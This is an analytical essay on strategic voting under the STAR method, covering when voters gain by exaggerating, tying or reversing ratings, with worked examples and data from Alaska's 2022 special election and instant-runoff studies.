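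Here $\sigma_i$ is the value of one more star for i in the scoring round, which is the chance that the star decides who reaches the runoff times the difference this makes to the voter's expected result. $r_{ij}$ is the chance that i and j meet in the runoff and a single vote decides it. The sign function is 1 if the ballot rates i above j, −1 if it rates i below j, and 0 if it ties them. The formula leaves out the much rarer elections in which one ballot could tip both rounds.

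The scoring term looks like the one for score voting, but it concerns a different race. Under score voting a star matters when two candidates are nearly tied for first place. Under STAR it matters when they are nearly tied for second, since first and second place both lead to the runoff. With three candidates,

$$\sigma_B = t_{BC}\,(V_{AB} - V_{AC}) + t_{AB}\,(V_{BC} - V_{AC})$$

where $t_{BC}$ is the chance that one star decides whether B or C joins A in the runoff, $t_{AB}$ is the chance that it decides whether A or B joins C, and $V_{AB}$ is what the voter expects from a runoff between A and B.

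For the voter who values A at 5, B at 3 and C at 0, a coin-toss runoff has an expected value of 4 if it is between A and B, and 2.5 if it is between A and C. If A is certain to be a finalist, a star that gets B into the runoff instead of C therefore gains the voter 1.5. But if A would beat C nine times in ten, the A–C runoff is worth 4.5, and the same star loses the voter 0.5, even though the voter likes B much better than C.

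A star for B can thus make A win, by putting B, whom A would beat, into the runoff in place of a candidate who would beat A. This cannot happen under score voting, where an extra star for B can only help elect B. Instant-runoff voting, which repeatedly eliminates the last-placed candidate and transfers those ballots until someone wins, has a similar effect. In *The probability of casting a pivotal vote*, Baltz (2022) uses the term "indirect pivotality" for a voter's ability to make one candidate win by ranking another.

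If A and B are both certain to reach the runoff, the stars have no effect in the scoring round. Every ballot that rates A above B is equally good, including the honest 5-3-0. Under score voting, that ballot is much weaker than a bullet vote in such a race.

The runoff term also invalidates the proof that middle ratings are never needed. That proof relied on the gain from a 5-3-0 ballot equaling the average gain from three 5-5-0 ballots and two 5-0-0 ballots. In a STAR runoff, 5-5-0 gives no vote between A and B, and 5-0-0 gives none between B and C, but 5-3-0 gives a full vote in both matchups. Its gain exceeds the average by $1.2\,r_{AB} + 1.2\,r_{BC}$, so a middle rating can be strictly better than either extreme.

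### When to separate two candidates

Suppose that the voter gives A 5 stars and C 0, and has to choose B's rating. Leaving out the A–C runoff, which B's rating doesn't affect, the gains are:

| Rating of B | Scoring round | A–B runoff | B–C runoff |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | $2r_{AB}$ | 0 |
| 1 to 4 | $\sigma_B$ per star | $2r_{AB}$ | $3r_{BC}$ |
| 5 | $5\sigma_B$ | 0 | $3r_{BC}$ |

Moving B's score between 1 and 4 stars doesn't change the voter's runoff vote, so the linear argument holds there. The best of these four scores is 4 if $\sigma_B$ is positive and 1 if it is negative. The voter then only has to decide whether to go one star further, to 5 in the first case or 0 in the second.

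Giving B a fifth star gains $\sigma_B$ but loses the runoff vote between A and B, which is worth 2 points of value times $r_{AB}$. So B should get 5 stars instead of 4 only if $\sigma_B > 2r_{AB}$. Let $\sigma_B = 0.6$ (as before, only the ratios matter), and suppose that B and C cannot both be finalists, so $r_{BC} = 0$.

| Rating of B | Gain if $r_{AB} = 0.5$ | Gain if $r_{AB} = 0.2$ |
|---|---|---|
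| 3 | 2.8 | 2.2 |
| 4 | 3.4 | 2.8 |
| 5 | 3.0 | 3.0 |

In the first race, giving B 4 stars is best, because the fifth star gives up the voter's runoff vote between A and B and the fourth does not. In the second race, a close A–B runoff is so unlikely that the fifth star is worth more than the vote it gives up. Even in the first race, rating B 5 stars, tied with A, beats the honest rating of 3 stars by 3.0 to 2.8, because the two extra stars add 1.2 and the lost runoff vote subtracts 1.0.

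At the bottom of the scale, removing B's last star gains $-\sigma_B$ in the scoring round but loses the runoff vote between B and C, which is worth $3r_{BC}$ points. With $\sigma_B = -0.6$, B should get 1 star, not 0, if $3r_{BC} > 0.6$, that is, if $r_{BC} > 0.2$. At $r_{BC} = 0.5$, giving B that star loses 0.6 in the scoring round and gains 1.5 in the runoff.

*Ranked Choice Voting And Condorcet Failure in the Alaska 2022 Special Election* (2023) uses the ranked ballots from the state's instant-runoff election for the US House to work out what could have happened under STAR. It assumes that voters who ranked all three candidates would give their second choice at least one star, to keep their order of preference in the runoff. If every such voter gave exactly one star, Mary Peltola would have the highest total, and Nick Begich would reach the runoff with 350,506 stars to Sarah Palin's 326,563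 and then beat Peltola. Begich had the fewest first choices of the three, so he would not have reached the runoff without those single stars.

With four candidates, a voter can exaggerate at both ends of the scale. A voter who values the candidates at 5, 3, 2 and 0 would honestly rate them 5-3-2-0. If the voter wants the second candidate in the runoff and the third out of it, and cares about every possible pairing, the best ballot is 5-4-1-0. This ballot exaggerates by putting three stars between candidates whom the voter values one point apart, but it keeps the voter's order and gives no two candidates the same score.

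### How much a star weighs against a runoff vote

The result depends on how large $\sigma_B$ is relative to the $r$ terms. The estimate below is a rough, unpublished calculation, accurate only to an order of magnitude.

Suppose ballots give every rating from 0 to 5 equally often, independently for each candidate. The difference between a ballot's ratings of two candidates then has a standard deviation of about 2.4 stars, while its runoff vote between them (+1, 0 or −1) has a standard deviation of about 0.9. Adding up thousands of ballots widens both margins by the same factor, so the margin in stars is spread a little over 2.5 times as widely as the margin in votes. If the expected margin is zero in both contests, any particular margin near zero is less likely in stars than in votes, and one star is about 0.4 times as likely to be decisive as one runoff vote.

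The ratio depends on how people fill in their ballots. It would be 1 if everyone who separated the two candidates put them one star apart, and 0.2 if they all put them five stars apart.

In the earlier race, A is certain to be a finalist, B and C are level for the other place, and any runoff is a coin toss. Getting B in instead of C is worth 1.5 to the voter, so $\sigma_B$ is 0.4 × 1.5 = 0.6. A meets B in half of these elections, so $r_{AB}$ is 0.5 on the same scale. These are the figures used in the first race above, where 4 stars beat 5 by 3.4 to 3.0.

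This table shows the results of the same calculation for voters who value B differently and for races in which another candidate is certain to reach the runoff. Each voter still values A at 5 and C at 0.

| Certain finalist | Race for the other place | B valued below 1.4 | B valued 1.4 to 3.6 | B valued above 3.6 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | B against C | 4 stars | 4 stars | 5 stars |
| C | A against B | 0 stars | 1 star | 1 star |
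| B | A against C | 1 to 4 stars | 1 to 4 stars | 1 to 4 stars |

Some of these ballots are far from honest. When A is certain of a place in the runoff, a voter who values B at 1 should still give B 4 stars, because B is a better opponent than C and the extra stars don't endanger A's place. When C is certain of a place, a voter who values B at 4 should give B only 1 star, because B is competing with A, the voter's favourite, for the other place. The runoff usually gives the voter a reason to stop one star short of the end of the scale, but not to rate B closer to their real opinion.

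Giving A and B the same score is the best vote in more cases than "rarely" suggests. In the first row, any voter who values B above about 3.6 does best to give both 5 stars, since such a voter loses little if B beats A. Equal scores can also be best when the runoff is lopsided. Suppose the voter again values B at 3, but A would beat B nine times in ten. If the uncertainty follows a bell curve, $r_{AB}$ drops to about 0.22. The A–B runoff is now worth 4.8 to the voter, which raises $\sigma_B$ to 0.92, and 5 stars beat 4 by 4.60 to 4.12. If A would instead lose to B nine times in ten, $r_{AB}$ is the same but $\sigma_B$ is only 0.28, and 4 stars beat 5 by 1.56 to 1.40.

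Separating the candidates is therefore better when their runoff could go either way and the voter cares who wins. Scoring them equally is better when the race for second place is much closer than the runoff, when the voter is nearly indifferent between the two, or when the favourite would win the runoff comfortably.

### Ogren's formula

A voter can't look up $\sigma$ and $r$ in a newspaper. Ogren (2023), in *Candidate Incentive Distributions*, needed something that simulated voters could work out from ordinary polls. The paper uses simulated elections to find which voters a candidate has most reason to court, and one set of runs has everyone voting strategically. In the STAR runs the voters see a poll of honest ratings, with random errors whose standard deviation is 10 percentage points. From it they estimate $p_j$, each candidate's chance of winning, and then choose the scores $s_j$ that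 maximise

$$\sum_j \Big( q\, s_j f_j + \sum_k \mathrm{sign}(s_j - s_k)\, r_{jk} \Big)$$

with

$$f_j = \sum_k p_j\, p_k\,(1 - p_j - p_k)(u_j - u_k), \qquad r_{jk} = p_j\, p_k\,(u_j - u_k), \qquad q = 0.1$$

The parts work as follows:

- The product $p_j\,p_k\,(1 - p_j - p_k)$ estimates how likely j and k are to tie for second place in the scoring round. Both need to be strong, and somebody else has to be ahead of them, which is what the last factor measures.
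- Multiplying by $u_j - u_k$ and adding up over all rivals gives $f_j$, which plays the part of $\sigma_j$. It is positive if the voter mostly prefers j to the candidates with whom j might be competing for a place.
- The product $p_j\,p_k$ estimates how likely j and k are to meet in the runoff. Ogren's $r_{jk}$ already includes the difference in value, unlike the plain chance $r_{ij}$ used above.
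- The sign function credits the ballot for putting the two in the right order, whatever the gap.
- The weight $q$ sets the value of a star against the value of a runoff vote.

The outer sums count each pair twice in the runoff part, once as A against B and once as B against A, so breaking a tie is worth $2r_{jk}$.

For the voter with values 5, 3 and 0, suppose the chances of winning are 0.3 for A, 0.2 for B and 0.5 for C. Then $f_B$ is 0.03, and each star for B is worth 0.003. Separating A from B is worth 2 × 0.3 × 0.2 × 2 = 0.24, eighty times as much as a star for B, so the best ballot is 5-4-0.

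With three candidates, $1 - p_j - p_k$ is the third candidate's chance of winning, so the formula gives every pair the same chance of a tie for second, $p_A p_B p_C$. The polls therefore don't affect whether the voter should inflate or deflate B. The voter gives B 4 stars if B is worth more than the average of the three candidates and 1 star if B is worth less, though a voter who is nearly indifferent between B and another candidate may give both the same score. This rule is cruder than the table above, where the same voter gives B 4 stars or 1 depending on which finalist is certain. With four or more candidates, the polls do affect the choice.

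The factor $u_j - u_k$ is a second simplification. It values a place in the runoff by how much the voter likes the candidate who gets it. The fuller $\sigma_B$ values it by the result the voter can expect from the runoff, so it can favour a weak opponent over a better-liked strong one. Ogren deliberately leaves out such "pushover" tactics, citing studies of two-round elections in which few voters used them. Ogren also thinks an exact calculation of the best vote would assume far more skill than real voters have.

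The weight $q$ hardly matters. Ogren tested different values in 250,000 simulated elections with 31 voters each, all but one voting sincerely, and found that $q$ had very little influence on how well the strategy worked. The three-candidate case suggests why. For the voter with values 5, 3 and 0, every positive $q$ up to 4 leads to the same 5-4-0 ballot, because a star is worth so little next to a runoff vote. The rough estimate of 0.4 for a star's relative chance of being decisive puts much more weight on the scoring round than Ogren's formula does, and it is why the table above contains ties that the formula would avoid. If the estimate is nearer the truth, voters who follow the formula pass up some profitable ties. (Ogren's program also searches by changing one candidate's score at a time, so it finds the best ballot only approximately.)

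*Candidate Incentive Distributions* is not quite consistent about whether STAR rewards strategic exaggeration. It describes exaggeration in one note as rewarded under score voting but not under STAR, yet its explanation of the formula states that the scoring term "results in strategic exaggeration". The two statements agree only if exaggeration in the note means moving scores all the way to 5 and 0.

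### Polarized voting and honest inflation

Wolk and colleagues, who used the same strategy in earlier simulations, describe it as a balance. Voters use 5s and 0s instead of 3s and 2s to have more influence in the scoring round, but avoid giving the same score to several candidates who could win. Wolk and colleagues also define simpler strategies, which groups of voters might adopt without calculating anything.

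A polarized ballot rates every candidate either 5 or 0. The "inclusive" version gives 5 stars to everyone on the voter's side, while the "exclusive" version sets a higher cutoff for a 5. Honest inflation and honest deflation use the ratings 5, 4, 1 and 0 to boost a front-runner on the voter's side or block one on the other side. In one example of honest inflation, a voter gives 5 stars to the top candidates, 4 to the compromise candidates, 1 to an opposing front-runner and 0 to the last choice. The word "honest" is a little misleading, since these ballots keep the voter's order of preference but don't give honest ratings.

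For the voter who values four candidates at 5, 3, 2 and 0, with the middle two as front-runners, the ballots compare like this:

| Ballot | Ratings | Stars between the front-runners | Possible runoffs in which it counts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Honest | 5-3-2-0 | 1 | 6 of 6 |
| Honest inflation | 5-4-1-0 | 3 | 6 of 6 |
| Polarized | 5-5-0-0 | 5 | 4 of 6 |

Moving from the honest ballot to honest inflation triples the gap between the front-runners and keeps the voter's vote in every possible runoff. The polarized ballot widens the gap by two more stars, but the voter then has no vote in a runoff between their top two candidates or between their bottom two. In the simulations, both kinds of strategy brought only weak gains.

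Smith expects voters to polarize anyway. In a page on STAR for the Center for Range Voting, Smith argues that exaggerating to the maximum and minimum tends to turn score voting "and also STAR" into approval voting. This is correct when every ballot is polarized. A finalist's runoff votes then come from ballots that give that finalist 5 and the other 0. Ballots that give both finalists the same score add equally to both totals and count for neither in the runoff, so the finalist with more stars also has more runoff votes. The scoring leader, who is also the approval winner, therefore always wins.

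But polarized ballots are hard to sustain as a strategy once everyone uses them. If the scoring leader always wins the runoff, it makes no difference who comes second, and every $\sigma$ falls to practically zero. A single voter can then influence only a near-tie between the top two, where a one-star difference is enough to cast a full vote. Each voter would therefore do at least as well, and usually better, by breaking the ties on their own ballot. Under score voting, a voter has no reason to do anything but polarize when everyone else does.

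Advocates of STAR claim more than the theory supports. The Equal Vote Coalition's *Strategic STAR Voting* says that the runoff corrects for both minimising and maximising the scores of other candidates, because voters want to separate the candidates and every ballot has equal weight in the runoff. It concludes that nobody needs to give a "lesser evil" the full five stars. Most voters don't need to give the fifth star, but they may still need to give four, which can be two or three stars above their honest rating. A voter who likes the lesser evil almost as much as the favourite may have good reason to give the fifth as well. Equal weight in the runoff also doesn't help candidates whom exaggerated ratings have already kept out of it.

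The campaign's help page, STAR Voting's *strategic voting*, concedes that higher or lower scores might sometimes give a voter an edge, but says voters can't know in practice when such scores will help or hurt. Uncertainty does weaken the incentive to exaggerate. If a voter can't tell whether B is competing with A or with C, the positive and negative parts of $\sigma_B$ partly cancel, and an honest 3 loses little compared with 4 or 1. But polls often show which candidates are competing for second place, and the voter only needs to know the sign of $\sigma_B$ to choose between 4 and 1. The page also says such voting is more likely to backfire than to help, but the formula doesn't support that for moves between 1 and 4 stars, which don't change the runoff vote.

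The campaign's advice on tied scores is closer to the rule derived above. STAR Voting's *no preference* tells voters who are considering equal scores for two candidates to ask whether they would prefer one if the election came down to those two, and to score them differently if so. This test covers only the runoff. It leaves out the star that one candidate loses when the voter separates them, so it gives the wrong answer for a voter who slightly prefers A to B when B badly needs the fifth star to get past C.

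### More candidates than stars to spare

Separating candidates requires giving up more stars as the field grows. Suppose a voter wants to help three candidates and would give them all 5 stars under score voting. Lowering the third to 4 separates it from the other two and gives up one star. Separating the top two as well means lowering the second to 4 and the third to 3, which gives up one more star for each. The separation just below the favourite therefore requires giving up the most stars, and a voter willing to make only some separations should weigh its benefit against the loss of a star for both lower candidates.

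With six candidates, a ballot that gives everyone a different score must use 5, 4, 3, 2, 1 and 0 once each, so it is a plain ranking, with no room to inflate or deflate anyone without a tie. In the Python community forum thread *How to vote under STAR*, a programmer named Tim planned to vote this way in a six-candidate election for the language's steering council, so that the ballot would count in every possible runoff. Under plain score voting, Tim added, "I'm as likely as anyone to pass out only max and min scores". Shentrup, the score voting advocate, replied that there was no evidence that strategy is any different under STAR, and Tim conceded having no evidence either way about how other voters would behave. The two were partly arguing about different things, since the incentive to separate candidates follows from the counting rule, but finding out how many voters respond to it requires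 data from real ballots.

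## Abstaining in the runoff by giving tied ratings

A ballot that gives both finalists the same rating counts in choosing them but not in the runoff between them. It also leaves the gap between their star totals unchanged, since it adds the same amount to both. A high shared rating helped both finalists advance, while a ballot that rated both 0 helped only candidates who were eliminated before the runoff.

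Enough of these no-preference votes can change the winner. In this election of 100 voters, every candidate other than A and B is far behind.

| Voters | A | B | Runoff vote |
|---|---|---|---|
| 30 | 5 | 5 | none |
| 30 | 5 | 1 | A |
| 40 | 0 | 5 | B |
| **Total** | **300 stars** | **380 stars** | **B wins 40 to 30** |

The 30 voters in the first row slightly prefer A, so 60 of the 100 would rather have A than B. If those 30 had given B 4 stars, B's total would have dropped to 350, the finalists would have been the same, and A would have won 60 to 40. A would still have won if only 11 of them had done this, but 10 would have produced a 40–40 tie, which B would have won on stars.

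The fifth star for B achieved nothing, because no other candidate was close to taking B's place in the runoff. If the voters who gave it value A at 5 and B at 4.6, each of them lost only 0.4 when B won instead of A, while each voter in the second row lost 4. B won by ten votes, so no single voter in the first row could have changed the result.

### Ties at the top, ties at the bottom and forced ties

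The voters in the first row tied their ratings at the top of the scale by raising a compromise candidate's rating to match their favourite's. The Equal Vote Coalition calls this kind of inflation "expansive sincerity" and points out that the runoff "amplifies the voice" of voters who avoid such ties. In the example, that extra weight went mostly to B's 40 supporters. A tie at the top can still be a good choice under the earlier rule for separating two candidates, if the compromise badly needs the last star to reach the runoff.

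Ties at the bottom come from giving every opponent 0, which the Coalition calls "restrictive sincerity". Suppose 35 voters rate only A, 40 rate only B and 25 rate only C, each giving 5 stars. The totals are A 175, B 200 and C 125, and B beats A in the runoff by 40 to 35. If C's supporters all prefer A to B, they could have made A win the runoff 60 to 40 by giving A one star each. This would not have hurt C, who was already 50 stars behind A. Wolk and colleagues say an advantage of the runoff is that voters who oppose both finalists can still help prevent the worse result, but these voters can do so only by giving the lesser evil at least one star.

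A voter can avoid both of these ties with six candidates or fewer. With seven, at least one pair must share one of the six ratings. Eight candidates force at least two tied pairs, and thirteen force at least eight of the 78 possible pairs. STAR's designers accepted these forced ties. Wolk and colleagues report that early simulations showed diminishing returns from longer scales, and cite questionnaire research in which answers became little more reliable beyond six or seven options. The STAR Voting campaign likewise says that returns diminish at about six to eight ratings.

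A voter with too few ratings to separate every candidate should place the tie where it is least likely to matter. A tie is harmless if either candidate has no chance of reaching the runoff. Suppose a voter prefers seven candidates in the order P, Q, R, S, T, U, V, and R has no chance. The voter can rate them 5-4-4-3-2-1-0, tying R with Q, or 5-4-3-3-2-1-0, tying R with S. Either ballot separates every pair that could plausibly meet in the runoff. The ballots differ only by one star for R, so the choice between them hardly matters.

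When every candidate has a chance, the most similar pair isn't always the right one to tie, because the expected loss from a tie also depends on how likely a close runoff between the two is. If two front-runners differ by 0.2 in the voter's valuation and a close runoff between them has a relative chance of 3, the relative expected loss from tying them is 0.2 × 3 = 0.6. If two outsiders differ by 2 but a close runoff between them has a relative chance of 0.2, the loss is 2 × 0.2 = 0.4, so tying the outsiders is better.

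A tie near the top also leaves more stars for the candidates below it, so a voter worried about the scoring round may accept a tie there even if it sacrifices slightly more in the runoff.

### Is a no-preference vote wasted?

The STAR Voting campaign rejects the concern that a voter who ties the finalists has wasted a vote, saying that such votes "are counted exactly as the voter intended". In its example, a voter gives high scores to Carmen and David and lower ones to Blake and Erin. The ballot helps Carmen and David become the finalists, and the voter is content with either.

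The reply is right that a voter who truly likes both finalists equally has nothing to gain from a vote between them. Forcing that voter to choose would only add noise to the count. The ballot also helped keep Blake and Erin out of the runoff.

The 30 voters who slightly preferred A cast wasted votes by the STAR Voting campaign's own definition. Its page about wasted votes defines a wasted vote as one that the system doesn't count or that makes no difference when it otherwise could have, and those 30 ballots could have decided the runoff but didn't. The campaign accepts that this can happen under STAR when voters have a preference between the finalists but don't show it, which it calls "lazy voting".

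A voter who ties two candidates on purpose, to keep a much worse candidate out of the runoff, is neither lazy nor necessarily indifferent between the two. Giving up a vote between them in the runoff can be a reasonable precaution against a real risk, even if the worse candidate ends up falling short. But if that candidate was never a threat, the voter gave up the runoff vote for nothing.

Other voters tie candidates without meaning to give up their vote in the runoff. STAR counts a blank as 0, so leaving two unfamiliar candidates blank has the same effect as giving 0 to two candidates the voter detests. Rounding can also hide a preference. A voter who values A at 5, B at 4.6 and C at 0 and follows the proportional rule gives B 5 stars after rounding. These ratings are honest under the definition used in Wolk and colleagues' simulations. But the campaign advises voters to score two candidates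 differently if they would care which of them won, and a voter following that advice would have given B 4 stars.

The campaign also accepts that nobody can tell from a ballot alone whether a tie was deliberate. This weakens its assurance that no-preference votes record what voters intended. Checking this would require asking voters which finalist they preferred.

### What "majority winner" means when ballots abstain

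In the first example, 30 of the 100 voters abstained in the runoff by rating the finalists equally, so a finalist needed only 36 votes to win. B won 40 of the remaining 70 votes, or 57 per cent, but this was only 40 per cent of all ballots, and 60 per cent of the voters preferred A. Someone reporting the result could still use the 57 per cent figure to call B the majority winner.

The STAR Voting campaign describes the winner as the finalist preferred by a majority of voters who had a preference. That is true only if every voter who had a preference showed it. In the example, all 100 voters had a preference but only 70 showed one, and the majority of those 70 favored a different finalist than the majority of all 100.

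The campaign accuses instant-runoff voting, which Americans usually call ranked-choice voting, of producing a "false majority" by discarding ballots and counting only the rest, though it admits that no method can guarantee a majority of all votes cast. STAR's majority leaves out ballots in the same way, whatever counters call them.

The complaint has a factual basis. In *An Examination of Ranked Choice Voting in the United States, 2004-2022*, Graham-Squire and McCune (2023) studied 182 instant-runoff elections in which nobody had a majority of first choices. In 95 of them, the winner's final tally was less than half of all the votes cast. Limits on the number of rankings were part of the cause. The winner fell short of half in 57 of the 72 elections where voters could not rank every candidate, and in 38 of the 110 where they could. Graham-Squire and McCune add that if enough voters are indifferent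 among all but one or two candidates, no voting method can find a majority winner, so it would be unfair to blame the counting rule. The same defense applies to STAR to the extent that voters are really indifferent.

### Comparison with exhausted ballots

Under instant-runoff voting, a ballot is exhausted when the count has eliminated every candidate ranked on it. If this happens before the final round, the ballot has no vote between the last two candidates. An exhausted ballot and a no-preference vote in STAR both take part in the earlier counting, and neither adds to either finalist's tally. The campaign's page on wasted votes nevertheless calls the exhausted ballot "not counted" in the deciding round and the no-preference vote "counted". In *Dudum v. Arntz* (2011), a US appeals court held that exhausted ballots do count, but "for losing candidates", which is also true of a STAR ballot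 that gives both finalists 0.

Comparing the reasons ballots drop out is more useful. Burnett and Kogan (2015), in *Ballot (and voter) "exhaustion" under Instant Runoff Voting*, examined more than 600,000 ballots from four local elections in which voters could rank only three candidates.

| Election | Ballots exhausted | Exhausted ballots that ranked three different candidates | Winner's share of all votes |
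|---|---|---|---|
| San Francisco, 2011 | 27.1% | 60.4% | 43.4% |
| Oakland, 2010 | 11.6% | 48.5% | 45.1% |
| Pierce County, 2008 | 10.2% | 0.2% | 45.6% |
| San Leandro, 2010 | 9.6% | 17.1% | 45.7% |

Voters who ranked three different candidates had no space to rank more, but a STAR ballot would have let them rate the finalists too. The others ranked only one or two candidates, or marked the same one more than once. If they had filled in a STAR ballot the same way, they would have left both finalists at 0 and abstained again. Nearly all the abstaining voters in Pierce County were in this second group.

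Burnett and Kogan doubt that these voters were indifferent, because the finalists in each election were so far apart ideologically. If they are right, many STAR voters who give both finalists the lowest score would also prefer one to the other. But their evidence is indirect, and a voter can dislike two very different candidates equally.

A STAR ballot can express a preference in more of the possible final pairings than a ranked ballot with a low limit on rankings. New York City's 2021 Democratic primary for mayor had 13 candidates and allowed five rankings, so a voter who used all five left eight candidates unranked and abstained in 28 of the 78 possible final pairings. A STAR ballot can reduce that to eight pairings, but only if the voter spreads the candidates as evenly as possible over the six ratings. A voter who gives the top five 5, 4, 3, 2 and 1 stars and the rest 0 still abstains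 in 28. Without a limit, a ranked ballot can separate every pair, which a STAR ballot cannot do with more than six candidates.

*Ranked Choice Voting And Condorcet Failure in the Alaska 2022 Special Election* assumes that voters who ranked only one candidate would give the other two 0 stars under STAR. The election's instant-runoff count ended with Peltola against Palin, while STAR's runoff would almost certainly have been between Begich and Peltola.

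| | Instant runoff: Peltola–Palin | STAR: Begich–Peltola |
|---|---|---|
| Winner's votes | 91,266 | 87,859 |
| Loser's votes | 86,026 | 79,451 |
| Ballots with no vote between them | 11,290 | 21,272 |
| Winner's share of votes in the final | 51.5% | 52.5% |
| Winner's share of all 188,582 ballots | 48.4% | 46.6% |

Nearly twice as many voters would have abstained under STAR, and its winner would have had a smaller share of all ballots, because more people ranked only Palin than ranked only Begich. If the two methods had produced the same finalists, the same voters would have abstained. The 21,272 abstentions are more than twice Begich's lead of 8,408, but those voters probably would not have changed the result if they had expressed a preference. About 70 per cent of the Palin-only voters would have had to prefer Peltola to reverse it, and fewer than 10 per cent of Palin's voters who ranked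 a second choice chose Peltola.

Exhausted ballots seldom change the winner in other elections either. *Simpler Than You Think* (2026) used several models of voters' preferences to fill in the missing rankings in 110 ranked-choice contests from New York, Alaska and Portland, Oregon. In 107 of them, the completed ballots were very unlikely to change the result. Exhausted ballots can matter when the final round is close. In New York's 2021 mayoral primary, Eric Adams beat Kathryn Garcia by 7,197 votes after 140,202 ballots were exhausted, so Garcia would have won if those ballots had split 53 to 47 per cent in her favour.

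That reassurance does not apply to ties at the top of a STAR ballot. An instant-runoff ballot that ranks either finalist always counts in the final round. Under STAR, a voter who gives both finalists 5 stars has no vote in the runoff, even if they prefer one, and nothing makes these lost votes balance out between the two sides. In the 100-voter example, all 30 abstentions came from people who preferred A.

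The Alaska figures exclude this possibility because the model assumes that nobody gives a second choice more than 4 stars. If 8,409 of the 15,467 voters who ranked Begich first and Peltola second had given both 5 stars, and Peltola's supporters had still rated her above Begich, Peltola would have won the STAR runoff.

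## When STAR rewards reversing one's true order

The exaggerated STAR ballots so far all give the voter's favourite 5 stars. In some elections, though, a voter does better by rating another candidate above the favourite, and in others by rating the least liked candidate above the second choice.

### A favourite who reaches the runoff and loses

Under score voting, an extra star for the favourite, F, can only help to elect F. Under STAR, that star can also put F into the runoff in place of S, the voter's second choice. If F then loses to H, whom the voter likes least, and S would have beaten H, the extra star has made H win instead of S.

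A voting rule passes the favourite betrayal criterion, as Wolk and colleagues define it, if a voter who gains by rating another candidate above their favourite could always have done at least as well without doing so. Score voting passes, but Smith gives a 15-ballot example in which STAR fails.

| Voters | F | S | H |
|---|---|---|---|
| 7 | 4 | 0 | 5 |
| 5 | 1 | 5 | 0 |
| 2 | 1 | 5 | 4 |
| 1 | u | 1 | 0 |
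| **Total stars** | **35 + u** | **36** | **43** |

The last voter gives F a rating u, which can be anything from 2 to 5, so F has between 37 and 40 stars. H beats F 9 to 6 in the runoff. S misses the runoff by one to four stars, but would have beaten H there 8 to 7.

Now add a sixteenth voter who likes F best, S almost as much, and H not at all.

| Sixteenth ballot (F-S-H) | F | S | H | Runoff |
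|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5-4-0 | 42 to 45 | 40 | 43 | H beats F, 9 to 7 |
| 5-5-0 | 42 to 45 | 41 | 43 | H beats F, 9 to 7 |
| 0-5-0 | 37 to 40 | 41 | 43 | S beats H, 9 to 7 |

Any ballot that rates F at least as high as S elects H, as abstaining would, because F starts ahead of S and such a ballot cannot close the gap. Rating S at 5 and F at 0 elects S whatever u is. If the voter knew that u was 2, a milder reversal, with S at 5 and F at 3, would be enough, since S would then lead F by 41 stars to 40.

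To choose this ballot with certainty, the voter has to know four things about the other 15 ballots:

- H will be a finalist whatever the voter does.
- S is behind F for the other place, but by less than 5 stars.
- F would lose to H even with one more vote.
- S would beat H with the voter's help.

The voter doesn't need to know u, but that is nearly the only thing the example leaves uncertain.

Some of Smith's other examples don't require so much dishonesty. In one, 9 voters rate A 5, B 1 and C 0, 12 rate B 5, C 1 and A 0, and 8 rate C 5, A 1 and B 0. B has 69 stars, A 53 and C 52, and A wins the runoff 17 to 12. Smith correctly points out that B's supporters could have stopped A by rating C above B. But just one of them could also have stopped A by giving C 3 stars instead of 1 and leaving B at 5. C would then have reached the runoff with 54 stars, and B would have beaten C 21 to 8. Rating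 C above B is therefore unnecessary here, whereas the 15-voter example does require voters to reverse their true order.

### How sure the voter has to be

A voter can gain from reversing their true order without being certain who would win each runoff. Suppose that H is sure to be a finalist, that F and S are close for the other place, and that the voter values F at 5, S at 4 and H at 0. If F would beat H with probability p, a runoff between them has an expected value of 5p to the voter. If S would beat H with probability q, that runoff has an expected value of 4q. Each star for F makes a runoff between F and H more likely and one between S and H less likely, so it hurts the voter whenever 5p is less than 4q.

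If S has a 60 per cent chance of beating H, the voter should therefore favour S in the scoring round unless F's chance of beating H is at least 48 per cent. If forecasts of a runoff vote share have a standard deviation of 3 percentage points, those two chances correspond to expected vote shares about one point apart. In this situation the best ballot usually gives S 5 stars and F 1, because one star still ranks F above H and the ballot will count for F if those two meet in the runoff.

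The benefit of reversing F and S depends largely on the assumption that H is certain of a place in the runoff. If F and S could meet there instead, a voter who has reversed them might end up voting for the one they like less. If F is competing with H for a place, lowering F's score helps H.

The Equal Vote Coalition nevertheless writes that STAR "never encourages strong insincerity", its term for supporting anyone more than one's favourite. It argues that an honest 5 for the favourite could do harm only by knocking a more viable "lesser evil" out of the runoff, and that viability closely tracks star totals. It adds that a voter who fears this has every reason to send the stronger of the two to the runoff. But if the lesser evil is the stronger one and the two have similar star totals, sending that candidate through may mean rating the favourite lower. The argument shows at most that the harm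 is uncommon, so "never" is wrong.

In the Equal Vote Coalition's *Farewell to Pass/Fail*, Emily Dempsey states that STAR fails the favourite betrayal criterion, and the STAR Voting campaign accepts on its page about the criterion that STAR does not always pass. However, the Equal Vote Coalition's *STAR Voting and Ranked Choice* tells voters that giving their favourite 5 stars is "safe and smart", whether or not the favourite can win, and that benefiting from strategy would take "impossibly accurate polling data" in a close three-way race. This describes the situation of the voter in Smith's example fairly well, but not that of a voter who can see that one disliked candidate is well ahead and that the favourite is clearly the weaker of the two challengers.

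### Whether betrayal needs a cycle

In Smith's example, H beats F, F beats S and S beats H head to head, which is a Condorcet cycle. In *favorite betrayal under star*, bternarytau notes that people disagree about whether STAR can reward favourite betrayal without such a cycle. Dempsey says it can't, which would make the problem rare if cycles are rare.

A small election shows that this is mistaken.

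| Voters | F | S | H |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 3 | 0 | 5 |
| 4 | 0 | 5 | 4 |
| 8 | 4 | 5 | 0 |
| **Total stars** | **62** | **60** | **66** |

S beats both F and H by 12 to 10, so there is no cycle. However, S comes third on stars, and H beats F in the runoff 14 to 8. If one more voter casts an honest 5-3-0 ballot for F, S and H, the totals become 67, 63 and 66, and H still wins. Raising S to 5 doesn't change the result, because S remains third with 65 stars. If the voter rates S at 5 and F at 0, S reaches the runoff with 65 stars to F's 62 and beats H 13 to 10. S beats both F and H head-to-head even when the new voter's true preferences are included.

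The voter needs a second choice who is stronger than the favourite against H but not ahead on stars. A cycle can produce this, but here it happens because S is polarising, with 5 stars from 12 voters and none from the other 10, while F gets 3s and 4s from people who prefer somebody else. S is also the first choice of a majority. Smith's page states that such a candidate always wins a three-candidate STAR election, but this example disproves that. The Equal Vote Coalition's *Our take on FairVote's position regarding STAR Voting* (2018) accepts that a majority's favourite can lose, but calls it a rare case that requires a polarising candidate and two well-liked rivals.

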